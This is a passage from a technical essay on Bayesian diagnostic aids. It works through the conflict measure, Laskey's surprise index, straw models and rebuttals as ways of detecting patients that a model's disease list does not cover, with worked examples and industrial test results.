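A hospital with good records can count failures instead. If 20 out of 2,000 past patients turned out to have something other than A, B or C, the estimate is again 0.01, and it covers diseases that no expert would have listed. A short record can be misleading, though. An aid that fails for 1% of patients has a 5% chance of showing no failures in 300 patients. The count also misses patients whom nobody followed up. If a patient with D gets the treatment for A and recovers anyway, the hospital will probably record that she had A.

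If an expert estimates the chance of failure at 0.001, the estimate from the records is 0.019, and the two seem equally credible, the hospital should average them before applying the odds formula. The average is 0.01, so for findings that are 16 times as probable in uncovered patients, $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.139. Applying the formula to each estimate and then averaging the results gives 0.126, which is too low because it still weights the estimates equally, even though such findings are evidence for the higher one.

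Neither method works well for an argument that a failure is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let $\phi$ be the probability that the argument is flawed, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities of catastrophe if it is sound and if it is flawed. The overall probability of catastrophe is then

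$$(1-\phi)\,p_0 + \phi\,p_1.$$

This has the same form as the larger-world average, with "the argument is sound" as $q$. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues use journal retraction rates to show that one in a thousand is not pessimistic. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000. Cokol and colleagues estimated that it would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the retraction rate is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. For arithmetic errors, Ord and colleagues use hospital drug charts, where about 1 to 2% of doses are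 wrong, and conclude that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. Small error rates add up in a long argument. One safety analysis of a particle collider needed about 30 steps to conclude that the annual risk was below 2 in a billion. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%.

They also distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved a model error, like leaving D off a list of diseases. The bomb's designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

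Retraction rates and dosing errors are weak evidence of how often a diagnostic aid will be used on a patient whose disease is missing from its model. They are more useful as a check on overconfident estimates. If an expert claims that the aid's assumptions fail for only one patient in a million, the chance that the expert has made a mistake is much greater than one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that a physicist mentioned for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

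If the aid's software contains an arithmetic error, it may give wrong answers for every patient, so an alert about one of them would not be much use. The hospital should instead test the software, preferably against a second program written independently. Ord and colleagues point out that independent arguments reduce the chance of an undetected flaw, because all of them would have to fail together. Two programs based on the same textbook are not independent in this sense, because both may lack D.

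When an estimate is too uncertain to use, one can instead work out the value at which the decision would change. Ord and colleagues do this for the LHC. If 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable and there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They don't claim to know that chance, but they say nobody should assume it is that low without an argument.

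The same method helps with the diagnostic aid. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a threshold of 0.039, an alert is worth sending if the findings are at least four times as probable in patients the model doesn't cover as they are under the model. A doctor who can't give a number for $P^{\circ}(e)$ may still be able to say whether it is more than four times $P^a(e)$.

### Estimating the avoidable loss

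Suppose the hospital reviews the 20 past patients whom the model did not cover. Fifteen came to no harm. For the other five, a change of treatment would have prevented losses of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,500. These total 2,000, so $L$ is 100. Without the worst case, $L$ would be 26 and the threshold would rise from 0.039 to 0.141. The patient whose $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.139 would then no longer get an alert, so the decision depends on a single case out of 20. Large, rare losses make $L$ hard to estimate from a small sample. The hospital can again work backwards, and for this patient it needs to decide only whether $L$ is above about 27.

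The review should count only the loss an alert could have prevented. If D has no treatment, the harm it does is not part of $L$. A doctor who gets an alert still does not know that the patient has D. If a correct diagnosis would prevent a loss of 200 on average, but a doctor who changes course finds the right treatment only half the time and otherwise does no better than before, $L$ is 100.

The value of a correct diagnosis is therefore an upper bound on $L$, and it may be easier to estimate than $L$. Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, use a similar bound for models in health economics. They divide a model into parts, assign a probability distribution to the error in each part, and calculate the value of learning all the errors. They interpret the result loosely as an upper bound on the value of improving the model. If such a bound is lower than the cost of the work,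 the analyst can stop without making a more precise estimate.

### Deciding whether to analyse

These calculations take effort, so one could object that the hospital should first calculate whether they are worth doing. But that calculation takes effort too, and so on without end. Savage raised a version of this problem in 1967 with the example of someone betting on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with expected utility theory, the bettor must calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

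Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows that the idea of an optimal amount of analysis need not be incoherent. He starts with the available actions, adds the ways of thinking about which action is best, then the ways of thinking about how to think, and so on. If this sequence continues far enough, beyond every finite step, it reaches a point where the list of options already includes every way of analysing them. The person then picks the option that seems best. However, a theorist constructs the sequence, not the person deciding, so a hospital cannot use it to decide when to stop analysing.

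In practice, the top level of analysis can take very little time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, model a program whose answer has value $1 - e^{-0.1t}$ after $t$ seconds, with 0.04 subtracted for each second of delay. A short formula gives the best stopping time, 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the loss per second doubles, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02, while keeping to the old time would give −0.13. Using the formula takes a hundredth of a second, which lowers the net value by less than 0.001, so there is little reason to analyse whether to use it.

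*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that several decisions about analysis are computationally hard, and concludes that the policies suggested by decision theory are not always feasible. Poh and Horvitz therefore recommend that the analyst consider one refinement at a time, as if it were the last, and stop when none is worth the effort. They admit that this assumption is usually false, and the shortcut can miss two refinements that are valuable only together. *Defeasible Decisions* also accepts a less than optimal choice at the highest level, and moves the work of telling good strategies from bad ones to a time when no decision is pending.

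A hospital can do the same by setting the alert threshold in advance, so that the aid only has to compare two numbers when a patient arrives. The hospital also knows the most it could gain from further analysis. For the patient whose $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.139, knowing for certain whether the model applies is worth only 1.72, so an analysis that costs more than that isn't worth doing, and neither is analyzing whether to do it.

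Heckerman and Jimison are more cautious about their own method. They write that it is "merely a first step in a useless infinite regress" if people can't judge intuitively when it is worth using, and they leave it to experiments to show whether people can. This worry seems fair for one-off decisions, but less so for an aid used with thousands of patients, because the hospital can spread the cost of one analysis over all of them.

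Doubts about an estimate often change the decision less than one might expect. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90% chance that their own argument is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be kept. The probability of catastrophe would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Similarly, if the true value is equally likely to be the hospital's $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 or zero, the average is 0.005. For findings with a likelihood ratio of 16, $\varepsilon^*$ is then 0.074, and an alert is still worth sending.

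### Losses with no upper limit

Some possibilities outside the model are terrible. If $L$ has no upper limit, the threshold for $\varepsilon^*$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the aid should apparently send an alert about every patient. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, discusses a similar objection, called "Pascal's mugging", that a large enough claimed loss could prohibit almost anything if tiny probabilities matter. The paper replies that the objection does not apply to AI risks, its own subject, because their claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The same reply works for a patient whose $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.139, but not for one whose $\varepsilon^*$ is one in a million.

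Ord and colleagues answer a version of the objection in which nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that, since there is no plausible way for this to happen, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses balance. An alert can lead to disaster too, for example if the doctor abandons the right drug or keeps another patient waiting. If $p$ is the probability that silence leads to some enormous loss $M$, and $p'$ is the probability that an alert does, the loss adds $(p - p')M$ to the value of the alert. Without any reason to think that $p$ and $p'$ differ, this term is zero, however large $M$ is.

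This reply is weak if $M$ has no limit, because even the slightest difference between $p$ and $p'$ can then outweigh everything else. It works much better if losses are limited, as they are for a decision about one patient's treatment. If the worst outcome is as bad as 100,000 interruptions and the two probabilities differ by one in a million, that difference changes the expected loss by only a tenth of an interruption.

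Some enormous losses do have a plausible cause. D might be contagious and often fatal, so that one missed case could start an outbreak. The hospital then has a specific reason to think that not alerting is more dangerous than alerting, and $L$ should include the harm from an outbreak. If the threshold then becomes so low that every patient would trigger an alert, it would be better to add D to the model or test every patient for it. The hospital can do either because someone has already thought of D.

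## Detecting doubtful cases with a simple comparison model

Nobody knows the distribution of findings in patients the model does not cover, so a warning sign has to be based on the model's own probabilities, or on comparing them with a second distribution simple enough to write down.

### Why a low probability is not a signal

With enough findings, every patient's findings have a probability below any fixed cut-off, so the system can't decide when to alert the doctor just by checking whether the findings are very improbable under the model. Laskey (1990) gives the example of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most likely result of ten tosses is ten heads, which has a probability of only 0.35. For 100 tosses, the most likely result has a probability below 3 in 100,000.

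A useful measure has to compare the findings with others that the patient might have had. Suppose the patient in the toy example has three findings, which are independent of each other given the disease and have these probabilities:

| Disease | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Finding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.80 |

Each disease has one typical finding, and this patient has all three. The probability of having all three findings is 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0038 in disease A and 0.0002 in B and C. These figures are the same as before, so the aid again reports A with probability 0.95.

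In 1976, Habbema proposed marking some combinations of findings as surprising. Every combination in the surprising set must be less probable than every combination outside it, and the set's total probability must stay below a threshold. Jensen and colleagues report that he thought a threshold between 1% and 10% realistic. In the toy example, the least probable combinations are all three findings together (0.002), findings 2 and 3 without 1 (0.006), 1 and 2 without 3 (0.014), and 1 and 3 without 2 (0.095). With a threshold of 5%, the first three are surprising, because their probabilities total 0.022 and adding the fourth would bring the total to 0.117. The threshold also limits false alerts, because the probability that a patient the model covers has a surprising combination is no higher than the threshold.

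Laskey suggested dividing the probability of the findings by its expected value, the average probability over all possible combinations of findings, weighted by how often each occurs. Ten heads then look unremarkable, because their probability is about 2.5 times the expected value. For the patient with all three findings, the probability is 0.002 and the expected value is 0.243, so the ratio is below 0.01.

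Both methods need the probabilities of combinations that did not occur. Three yes-or-no findings have eight possible combinations, but 30 have more than a billion. By 1991, Laskey considered both methods, one of them her own, impractical for the networks that researchers were using.

### The conflict measure

Jensen and colleagues proposed a measure that uses only what the doctor has observed. They reasoned that the findings of a covered patient should support each other, because they have a common cause. If so, the whole set should be more probable than it would be if the findings were unrelated. Their *conflict measure* is positive when the opposite is true:

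$$c_J = \log_2 \frac{P^a(e_1)\,P^a(e_2)\cdots P^a(e_n)}{P^a(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n)}.$$

The logarithm has base 2, so the ratio doubles with each additional point.

A probabilistic network computes the numerator and denominator of this fraction during ordinary updating. Before the examination, the aid assigns probabilities of 0.4845 to finding 1, 0.255 to finding 2 and 0.263 to finding 3. Their product, 0.0325, is the numerator.

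When the doctor enters finding 1, disease A becomes almost certain, and the probability of finding 2 drops from 0.255 to 0.032. After she enters finding 2, the probability of finding 3 is 0.129. The denominator is the product of each finding's probability just before she entered it, 0.4845 × 0.0321 × 0.1286 = 0.002. The ratio is therefore 16.2, and $c_J$ is 4.02, with 2.99 from finding 2 and 1.03 from finding 3. Entering the findings in another order would change the contributions but not the total.

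The next table gives $c_J$ for all eight combinations. The absence of a finding counts as evidence too.

| Findings present | Probability under the model | Probability if unrelated | $c_J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 4.02 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 2.43 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.014 | 0.091 | 2.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.004 |
| None | 0.116 | 0.283 | 1.29 |
| 3 only | 0.160 | 0.101 | −0.66 |
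| 2 only | 0.233 | 0.097 | −1.27 |
| 1 only | 0.374 | 0.266 | −0.49 |

In an example from Jensen and colleagues, a burglar alarm goes off while a seismometer, which should register a burglar's footsteps, reads zero. The updated probabilities of a burglary and an earthquake do not look odd. However, $c_J$ is 4.5, which flags the case. Habbema's method could flag it too, because all outcomes no more likely than this one have a total probability of 3%.

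They also tried the measure on part of MUNIN, the network for muscle and nerve disorders. The network's builder gave them a complete set of normal findings, which should not have conflicted, but $c_J$ was 23.3, meaning the set was about ten million times less probable than if the findings had been unrelated. Because $c_J$ is a sum, they could trace most of it to one part of the network. The builder then realized that he had given them one wrong measurement, 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the right value, $c_J$ fell to −1.5. The result is more convincing because nobody had planted the error, but it is only one case.

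### Positive values when the model is right

Jensen and colleagues treat any positive $c_J$ as a sign of possible conflict. Laskey shows that $c_J$ can be positive more than half the time even when the model is exactly right. Her example has two pieces of evidence, $x$ and $y$, each with three possible values. Each cell below gives the probability of a pair of values, followed by its $c_J$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
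|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.1125; −0.0143 | 0.11; 0.0073 | 0.11; 0.0073 |
| $x_2$ | 0.1125; −0.0143 | 0.11; 0.0073 | 0.11; 0.0073 |
| $x_3$ | 0.11; 0.0289 | 0.1125; −0.0143 | 0.1125; −0.0143 |

For example, $x_3$ and $y_1$ each have a total probability of 0.335. If they were unrelated, they would occur together with probability 0.335 × 0.335 = 0.1122, which is slightly more than 0.11, so $c_J$ is slightly positive. Five of the nine pairs have positive values. Each of these pairs has a probability of 0.11, so $c_J$ is positive with probability 0.55. (The paper prints −0.0413 for the negative entries, but its own probabilities give −0.0143, so two digits have probably changed places.)

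These positive values are tiny. Even for the pair with the largest value, independence fits only 2% better than the true model. The average of $c_J$, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is about −0.00007.

Laskey points out that the expected value of $c_J$ is never positive if the model holds, because the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, and the ratio inside the logarithm averages at most 1. The expected value is minus the information-theoretic distance from the assessed model to a model with the same separate probabilities but no links between the pieces of evidence. Stronger links make it more negative. For the diagnostic aid, the expected value is −0.375.

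Even so, $c_J$ is positive for 23% of the patients whom the aid's model covers, and half of these patients have none of the three findings. If the aid alerted the doctor at every positive value, it would interrupt her for the full 23%, so it makes more sense to alert her only when $c_J$ is large.

### Straw models and the surprise index

When $c_J$ is positive, a model in which the findings are unrelated fits the patient better than the aid's own model does. Nobody believes that the findings are unrelated, since the whole purpose of the aid is to infer diseases from them. This independence model is one example of a straw model, $P^s$, and Laskey shows that other simple distributions can serve the same purpose. Her *surprise index* is

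$$c_S = \log_2 \frac{P^s(e)}{P^a(e)},$$

and $c_J$ is the special case in which the straw model treats the findings as independent.

Her Theorem 1 limits how often the index can be large for covered patients. If the assessed model holds, $c_S$ exceeds $K$ with probability at most $2^{-K}$. To prove this, let $S$ be the set of all combinations of findings for which $c_S$ exceeds $K$, so that $P^s(e) > 2^K P^a(e)$ for every combination in $S$. Then

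$$1 \ge \sum_{e \in S} P^s(e) \ge 2^K \sum_{e \in S} P^a(e).$$

The last sum is the probability, under the assessed model, that the index exceeds $K$. Dividing by $2^K$ gives the result.

The proof assumes nothing about the straw model except that its probabilities add up to no more than 1. It therefore works for any network and any number of findings, and it doesn't require listing the combinations that did not occur. With $K = 4$, at most 6.25% of covered patients exceed the threshold. Habbema's method offers the same kind of guarantee but requires much more computation.

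The actual rate can be far below the limit. In the toy example, $c_J$ exceeds 4 for 0.2% of covered patients. It exceeds 2 for 2.2% of them, although the theorem allows up to 25%. A corollary extends the limit to a mixture of covered and uncovered patients. If 1% of patients are uncovered, at least 92.8% of all patients have an index no higher than 4.

The hospital must choose the straw model before seeing the patient's findings, because afterwards someone could always write a model that predicted exactly those findings. Laskey calls this the "20-20 hindsight" model. For the patient with all three findings, it would fit 500 times better than the aid's model, giving an index of almost 9. With enough findings, it would make every patient look suspicious.

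Trying many straw models causes a milder version of this problem. If the aid uses ten of them and alerts the doctor when any index exceeds 4, the guaranteed limit on false alerts rises from 6.25% to 62.5%. The hospital can keep the limit at 6.25% by averaging the ten distributions into a single straw model, but the resulting index may be up to 3.3 points lower than the highest of the ten separate indices.

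### Failures that go unnoticed

Theorem 1 does not guarantee that the index will be high when the model fails. Suppose the aid is used on 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are uncovered, and 3.2% of the uncovered patients have all three findings, as in the earlier example. About 20 covered patients and 3 uncovered ones will have a $c_J$ above 4. If the aid alerts the doctor about these 23, 3 of the alerts will be correct, and the doctor will get no alert about the other 97 uncovered patients. Some of the 97 may have disease D with finding 1 alone, which gives them a $c_J$ of −0.49 and makes them look like typical cases of A.

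If the straw model were identical to $P^{\circ}$, the true distribution for uncovered patients, $2^{c_S}$ would equal the likelihood ratio in the odds formula for $\varepsilon^*$. The less the straw model resembles $P^{\circ}$, the less informative the index is about the failure probability. Laskey therefore advises modellers to think about how their model might fail and to choose a straw model that is easy to compute but captures some features of those failures.

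For example, the hospital might worry that a faulty machine reports each finding at random. A straw model for this failure gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8. The index then rises from 4.02 to 5.97 for the patient with all three findings and from 2.43 to 4.29 for a patient with findings 2 and 3, but falls from 1.29 to 0.11 for a patient with no findings. This straw model is better at finding random errors, but there is no reason to expect it to be better at finding D. Laskey also builds a straw model from rebuttals, which are stated conditions under which one part of the model does not apply.

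### A conflict that the independence model misses

The choice of straw model can determine whether the aid reports a conflict. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (Kim and Valtorta, 2013; first published in 1995) describes a program that builds a straw model automatically. Kim and Valtorta demonstrate it on a fictitious network for liver and breast cancer.

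In this network, most men drink alcohol, which raises the risk of liver cancer, and hardly any men get breast cancer. The two cancers therefore rarely occur together. A positive result from palpation (examination by touch) points to breast cancer, diabetes points to liver cancer, and a positive X-ray can come from either.

The program needs only a list of the variables the user wants to diagnose and a list of those that are evidence. It drops all the others, here age, gender and alcohol, and arranges the rest in two layers, with every disease linked to every piece of evidence. It fills in the probabilities by entering each combination of diseases into the original network and reading off the probability of each finding. The two cancers occur independently in the resulting straw model because the program dropped the variables that related them.

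The original model gives a probability of 0.0388 that a patient has all three findings. If the findings were independent, the probability would be 0.252 × 0.365 × 0.247 = 0.0227, so $c_J$ is −0.77 and indicates no conflict. The two-layer model gives 0.0551, so its index is 0.51, which Kim and Valtorta count as a conflict.

Recalculating from their tables shows why the independence model doesn't detect the conflict. For palpation and diabetes alone, $c_J$ is 0.46, because these findings point to cancers that rarely occur together. The positive X-ray fits well with both findings, so it lowers the total by a little over 1.2, more than enough to hide the conflict between them.

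An index of 0.51 is still weak evidence of a problem. Theorem 1 allows a value that high for up to 70% of the patients the original model covers, although the actual figure in this network is about 4%. Kim and Valtorta misstate the theorem as an equality, which would make the two figures the same. They also treat any positive index as a conflict in their example. Under that rule, their straw model would produce alerts for 55% of covered patients. Most of these patients have none of the three findings and an index of only 0.05.

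The example shows that a two-layer model can detect a conflict that the independence model misses, but its data are invented, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. Kim and Valtorta ask for tests on more realistic models. They expect the two-layer model to be more accurate because it keeps more of the original structure. They warn that it won't always be, because it leaves out variables such as age.

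### The likelihood principle

Habbema's method and Laskey's 1990 ratio are also open to an objection in principle, because both judge the model partly by data that nobody observed. Many Bayesians accept the *likelihood principle*, under which the evidence for or against a hypothesis depends only on how probable it made the observed data.

The diagnostic aid illustrates why this principle is attractive. Suppose the laboratory introduces an extra test for patients with none of the three findings, and the test has 100 equally common results. Under the model, each result has a probability of about 0.0012, lower than the 0.002 for all three findings together. Habbema's total for the patient with all three findings therefore rises from 0.002 to 0.118, and that patient no longer counts as surprising. Yet the laboratory never ran the new test on this patient, and the model fits the patient's findings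 no better than before.

Laskey replies in a footnote that the principle applies to a reasoner's "true" model. An aid that had the full larger-world distribution would only need to condition it on the observed findings. A real aid has only an approximation, and she argues that unobserved data may be relevant to whether that approximation is still tenable. Bayesian predictive p-values make this kind of check by comparing the observed data with data the model would predict, and *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* describes them as widely used.

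Her reply seems right in general, but the extra test still changes Habbema's result for a reason unrelated to the patient. The surprise index avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities of the observed findings under two models. The hospital can put $2^{c_S}$ in the odds formula as a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio without considering unobserved findings. Those findings matter only if it uses Theorem 1 to limit false alerts, because $2^{-K}$ is a rate over all the findings that covered patients might have.

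### Later tests

The most detailed tests of the conflict measure come from industry. *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2006) describes work with a Danish energy consortium on alerts for a coal-fired power plant. The engineers could not list every possible fault or predict how each would affect the sensors, so Nielsen and Jensen built a network from 9,600 records of normal operation, each with 87 simultaneous observations, and used it to calculate $c_J$ for new records.

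They analysed two runs with real faults before discussing the results with the engineers. In one run, $c_J$ became positive at record 1136. The engineers later said that a pipe feeding coal into the plant had become clogged between records 1100 and 1144. In the other run, the values suggested that something was already wrong at the start, and the engineers confirmed that a temperature sensor had been faulty. These results are impressive for a method that had no information about faults, but two faults are too few to estimate a detection rate.

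A third run involved unusually wet coal, which made the plant harder to regulate but was not a fault. Nearly all the values stayed below zero, as they should have. The values averaged −7.44, compared with −19.96 during normal operation in the run with the clogged pipe, so a value below zero can still be unusually high.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated data from an oil production facility with 140 sensors. The value of $c_J$ stayed negative through every fault, so a threshold of zero would have missed them all. Nielsen and Jensen explain that the sensors agree so strongly in normal operation that $c_J$ is far below zero, and a few conflicting readings cannot make it positive. The X-ray masks the conflict in the cancer network in the same way. Large faults still caused clear jumps in $c_J$, but small ones were harder to see.

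*Alert Systems for production Plants* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2005), an earlier account of these tests, left the automatic detection of such jumps to future research. Nielsen and Jensen's 2006 paper adds a method that compares recent values of $c_J$ with slightly older ones. The method responded to the clogged pipe, but it also responded to an ordinary change in the plant's load, and its results depended heavily on its settings. A diagnostic aid usually has no earlier readings for a new patient, but it could compare the patient's $c_J$ with the values for past patients who had the same tests. This might reveal a conflict even when $c_J$ is negative.

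In *Gradual vs. Binary Conflicts in Bayesian Networks Applied to Sensor Failure Detection*, Krüger used a modified conflict measure to find failing sensors in a simulated air surveillance system. His program compared each sensor's reports with the combined reports of the others. It counted the conflicts over the last 100 cases and flagged any sensor with far more than its normal number. With a well-chosen threshold, it detected 90.2% of failing sensors and cleared 88.0% of working ones. However, only about 5% of the sensors were failing, so these rates imply that roughly seven in ten flagged sensors were working.

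Averaging the sizes of the conflicts instead of counting them gave slightly worse results, correctly identifying 86.2% of failing sensors and 82.8% of working ones. Both methods look for a pattern over many cases, so they could help a hospital find a laboratory machine that keeps giving wrong results but could not identify an individual patient with D.

*Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) tested conflict measures on CHILD, a network for diagnosing congenital heart disease based on the knowledge of specialists at a London children's hospital. The aim was to find which of an AI system's diagnoses might be unacceptable given a child's age and whether the child had been short of oxygen at birth. The researchers paired each of the 40 possible combinations of four reported findings with its most likely diagnosis and considered each pair in six contexts,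 which gave 240 cases.

The original conflict measure flagged 28 of these cases. A second measure, which detects only conflict between the diagnosis and the findings as a whole, flagged 12. It flagged 5 when its threshold varied by context instead of staying at zero. Only one case was flagged by all three methods, out of 38 flagged by at least one. Onnes and colleagues conclude that zero is not necessarily a suitable threshold for their purpose. Their cases had no independently verified answers, so the results do not show which method was right when they disagreed. The cases also contained only diseases that CHILD represents, so the test gives no estimate of how often a conflict measure would detect a patient with D.

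## Telling uncovered cases from rare ones

A high surprise index can mean that the model does not cover the patient, or that the patient has a rare disease the model handles correctly. In an example from Kim and Valtorta, a program that classifies geological resources assigns a very low probability to the data from a moon rock, and its user can't tell whether the rock is an unusual sample or something the program was not built to classify.

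The same problem arises if the diagnostic aid's model includes a rare disease, F. Suppose F affects one patient in 1,000 and produces each of the three findings with probability 0.9, independently. For the patient with all three findings, the aid now assigns probability 0.70 to A and 0.27 to F. The conflict measure $c_J$ is 3.58, down only slightly from 4.02. If this patient has F, an alert would be a false alarm.

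### Checking a rare explanation

Laskey suggests looking for a hypothesis within the model that would make the findings probable, then checking for something else that the hypothesis predicts and its rivals do not. If the prediction comes true, the index will usually fall.

In Jensen and colleagues' burglar alarm example, the alarm went off while the seismometer read zero. They add a flood, with a prior probability of 0.001, as a possible cause. $c_J$ remains 4.5, but the two readings raise the probability of a flood to about 0.05. The owner then sees heavy rain, which raises that probability to 0.84.

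They also give a rule for finding such explanations automatically. A hypothesis $H$ can explain a conflict away if

$$\log_2 \frac{P^a(H \mid e)}{P^a(H)} > c_J.$$

By Bayes's theorem, this is true whenever the findings are more probable under $H$ than they would be if unrelated. The prior probability of $H$ cancels out, so F would pass even if it affected only one patient in a million. The rule therefore identifies explanations worth checking, which may still be unlikely.

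Suppose a further test for F is positive for 90% of patients with F and 1% of everyone else, including patients the model does not cover. As before, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and 3.2% of uncovered patients have all three findings. The last row uses the running values for the costs of an alert.

| | Before the test | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of F under the model | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
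| $c_J$ | 3.58 | −0.93 | 3.98 |
| Failure probability $\varepsilon^*$ | 0.106 | 0.005 | 0.135 |
| Net value of an alert | +3.4 | −1.8 | +4.9 |

An immediate alert is worth sending, but the aid could wait for the result and send an alert only if it is negative. A positive result has a probability of 0.22 and would save the doctor from an alert with a net value of −1.8, so waiting gains 0.39 on average. In general, if a result that rules out an alert has probability $p$ and leaves a failure probability of $\varepsilon_+$, testing first is better than an immediate alert when the cost of the test is less than

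$$p\,\{c + h[(1-\varepsilon_+)D - \varepsilon_+ L]\}.$$

This can't exceed $c + hD$, which is 2 in the example. A test that is 0.39 as burdensome as an interruption has to be one the aid can do by itself, such as looking up an old laboratory result, because asking the doctor to order a test would already interrupt her.

The test may still be worth ordering because it improves treatment. If the doctor would otherwise treat these patients for A, and treating someone with F for A loses 20, then finding F in about 22% of them avoids an average loss of 4.3 per patient.

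If F affected only one patient in 100,000, most patients with a positive result would not have it, and a positive result would leave $\varepsilon^*$ at 0.108. The aid should then send an alert whatever the result, so the test would not help with that decision.

A fall in the index can also be misleading. Suppose the missing disease, D, resembles F so closely that 90% of uncovered patients test positive too. A positive result would lower $c_J$ to −0.93 as before, but raise $\varepsilon^*$ from 0.106 to 0.30. The index falls because the assessed model predicts a positive result better than the straw model does, and neither model includes D. The test therefore needs to distinguish F from the likely failures of the model as well as from A, B and C.

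Laskey recommends special attention for cases that were initially very improbable, even when the model covers them. The modeller may have taken less care over a rare disease, or a program that builds networks automatically may have left out details that matter only for patients with that disease.

### Rebuttals

A further test helps when the model contains a plausible rare explanation. If it doesn't, the aid may still be able to identify which of its assumptions has failed. In 1990, Laskey proposed attaching *rebuttals* to parts of a model, using Stephen Toulmin's term for exceptions to an argument. In her example, a robot finds its necklace missing and suspects the maid. It also stores two rebuttals, that it may have misplaced the necklace and that somebody else may have taken it. When a co-worker vouches for the maid, the robot considers who else could have taken the necklace and remembers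 that children were playing in the room.

In a probabilistic network, each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables that directly influence it. A rebuttal applies to one of these tables. For instance, "the laboratory mishandled the test for finding 2" applies to the table that gives the probability of finding 2 given each disease. The modeller can also add a general rebuttal, which Laskey calls "ceteris non paribus", to allow for an unspecified problem with that table.

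A full model of a rebuttal would have to describe everything that changes when it is true. Laskey instead uses a straw model in which a true rebuttal cuts the variable off from its parents. The variable then has a fixed distribution, $P^s(x \mid t)$, where $t$ means that the rebuttal is true. She also assumes that each rebuttal is independent of the others and of the rest of the network. If there is only one rebuttal, the likelihood ratio for it is

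$$\frac{P^s(e \mid t)}{P^s(e \mid \text{not } t)} = \sum_{x,y} P^a(x,y \mid e)\,\frac{P^s(x \mid t)}{P^a(x \mid y)},$$

where $x$ is a value of the variable and $y$ is a combination of values of its parents. Multiplying the prior odds of the rebuttal by this ratio gives its odds after the evidence.

For the original aid, without F, suppose a mishandled test for finding 2 is positive half the time. Disease A has a probability of 0.95 and produces finding 2 with probability 0.02, so it contributes 0.95 × 0.5/0.02 = 23.75 to the ratio. B and C contribute 0.02 and 0.40, for a total of 24.2. The table gives the same calculation for each finding, assuming the laboratory mishandles each test for one patient in 1,000.

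| Suspect result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the test was mishandled | Probability of A without that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 1 | 2.1 | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Finding 2 | 24.2 | 0.024 | 0.98 |
| Finding 3 | 3.9 | 0.004 | 0.61 |

The aid can now show the doctor the message "the result for finding 2 doesn't fit the others". This gives her something to check, unlike a general warning that the model may not apply.

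Finding 2 is the most suspect result but not the most useful one to check, because ignoring it only raises the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.98, while ignoring finding 1 lowers it to 0.24. The probability that both a finding's test was mishandled and the patient does not have A is about 16 in 10,000 for finding 1, 4 in 10,000 for finding 2, and 15 in 10,000 for finding 3. Laskey's 1990 paper suggests three ways to choose which exception to investigate first, based on its prior probability, how much it would change the conclusion, or how little it costs to check. As this example shows, a system should probably consider these together.

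Rebuttals can't easily identify a missing disease. The disease variable has no parents for a rebuttal to disconnect it from, and its possible values are still A, B and C. If a rebuttal to its table makes these three equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 0.7, so the findings make the rebuttal less probable. If the patient has D, one of the findings could look suspect instead, and the doctor might then blame the laboratory.

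Calculating these probabilities also takes work. Laskey notes that adding a rebuttal for every variable doubles the number of variables in the network, and that using the formula above generally takes about as much work as modelling the rebuttal explicitly. It takes less work to monitor only the combinations for which the straw model's probability is much higher than the assessed model's. In the aid, one such combination is disease A with finding 2, for which the straw model's probability is 25 times higher.

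If the network has several rebuttals, the formula is a good approximation only when the other rebuttals remain improbable. Rebuttals can also be true together. For example, if the laboratory switched two patients' blood samples, all three results could be wrong.

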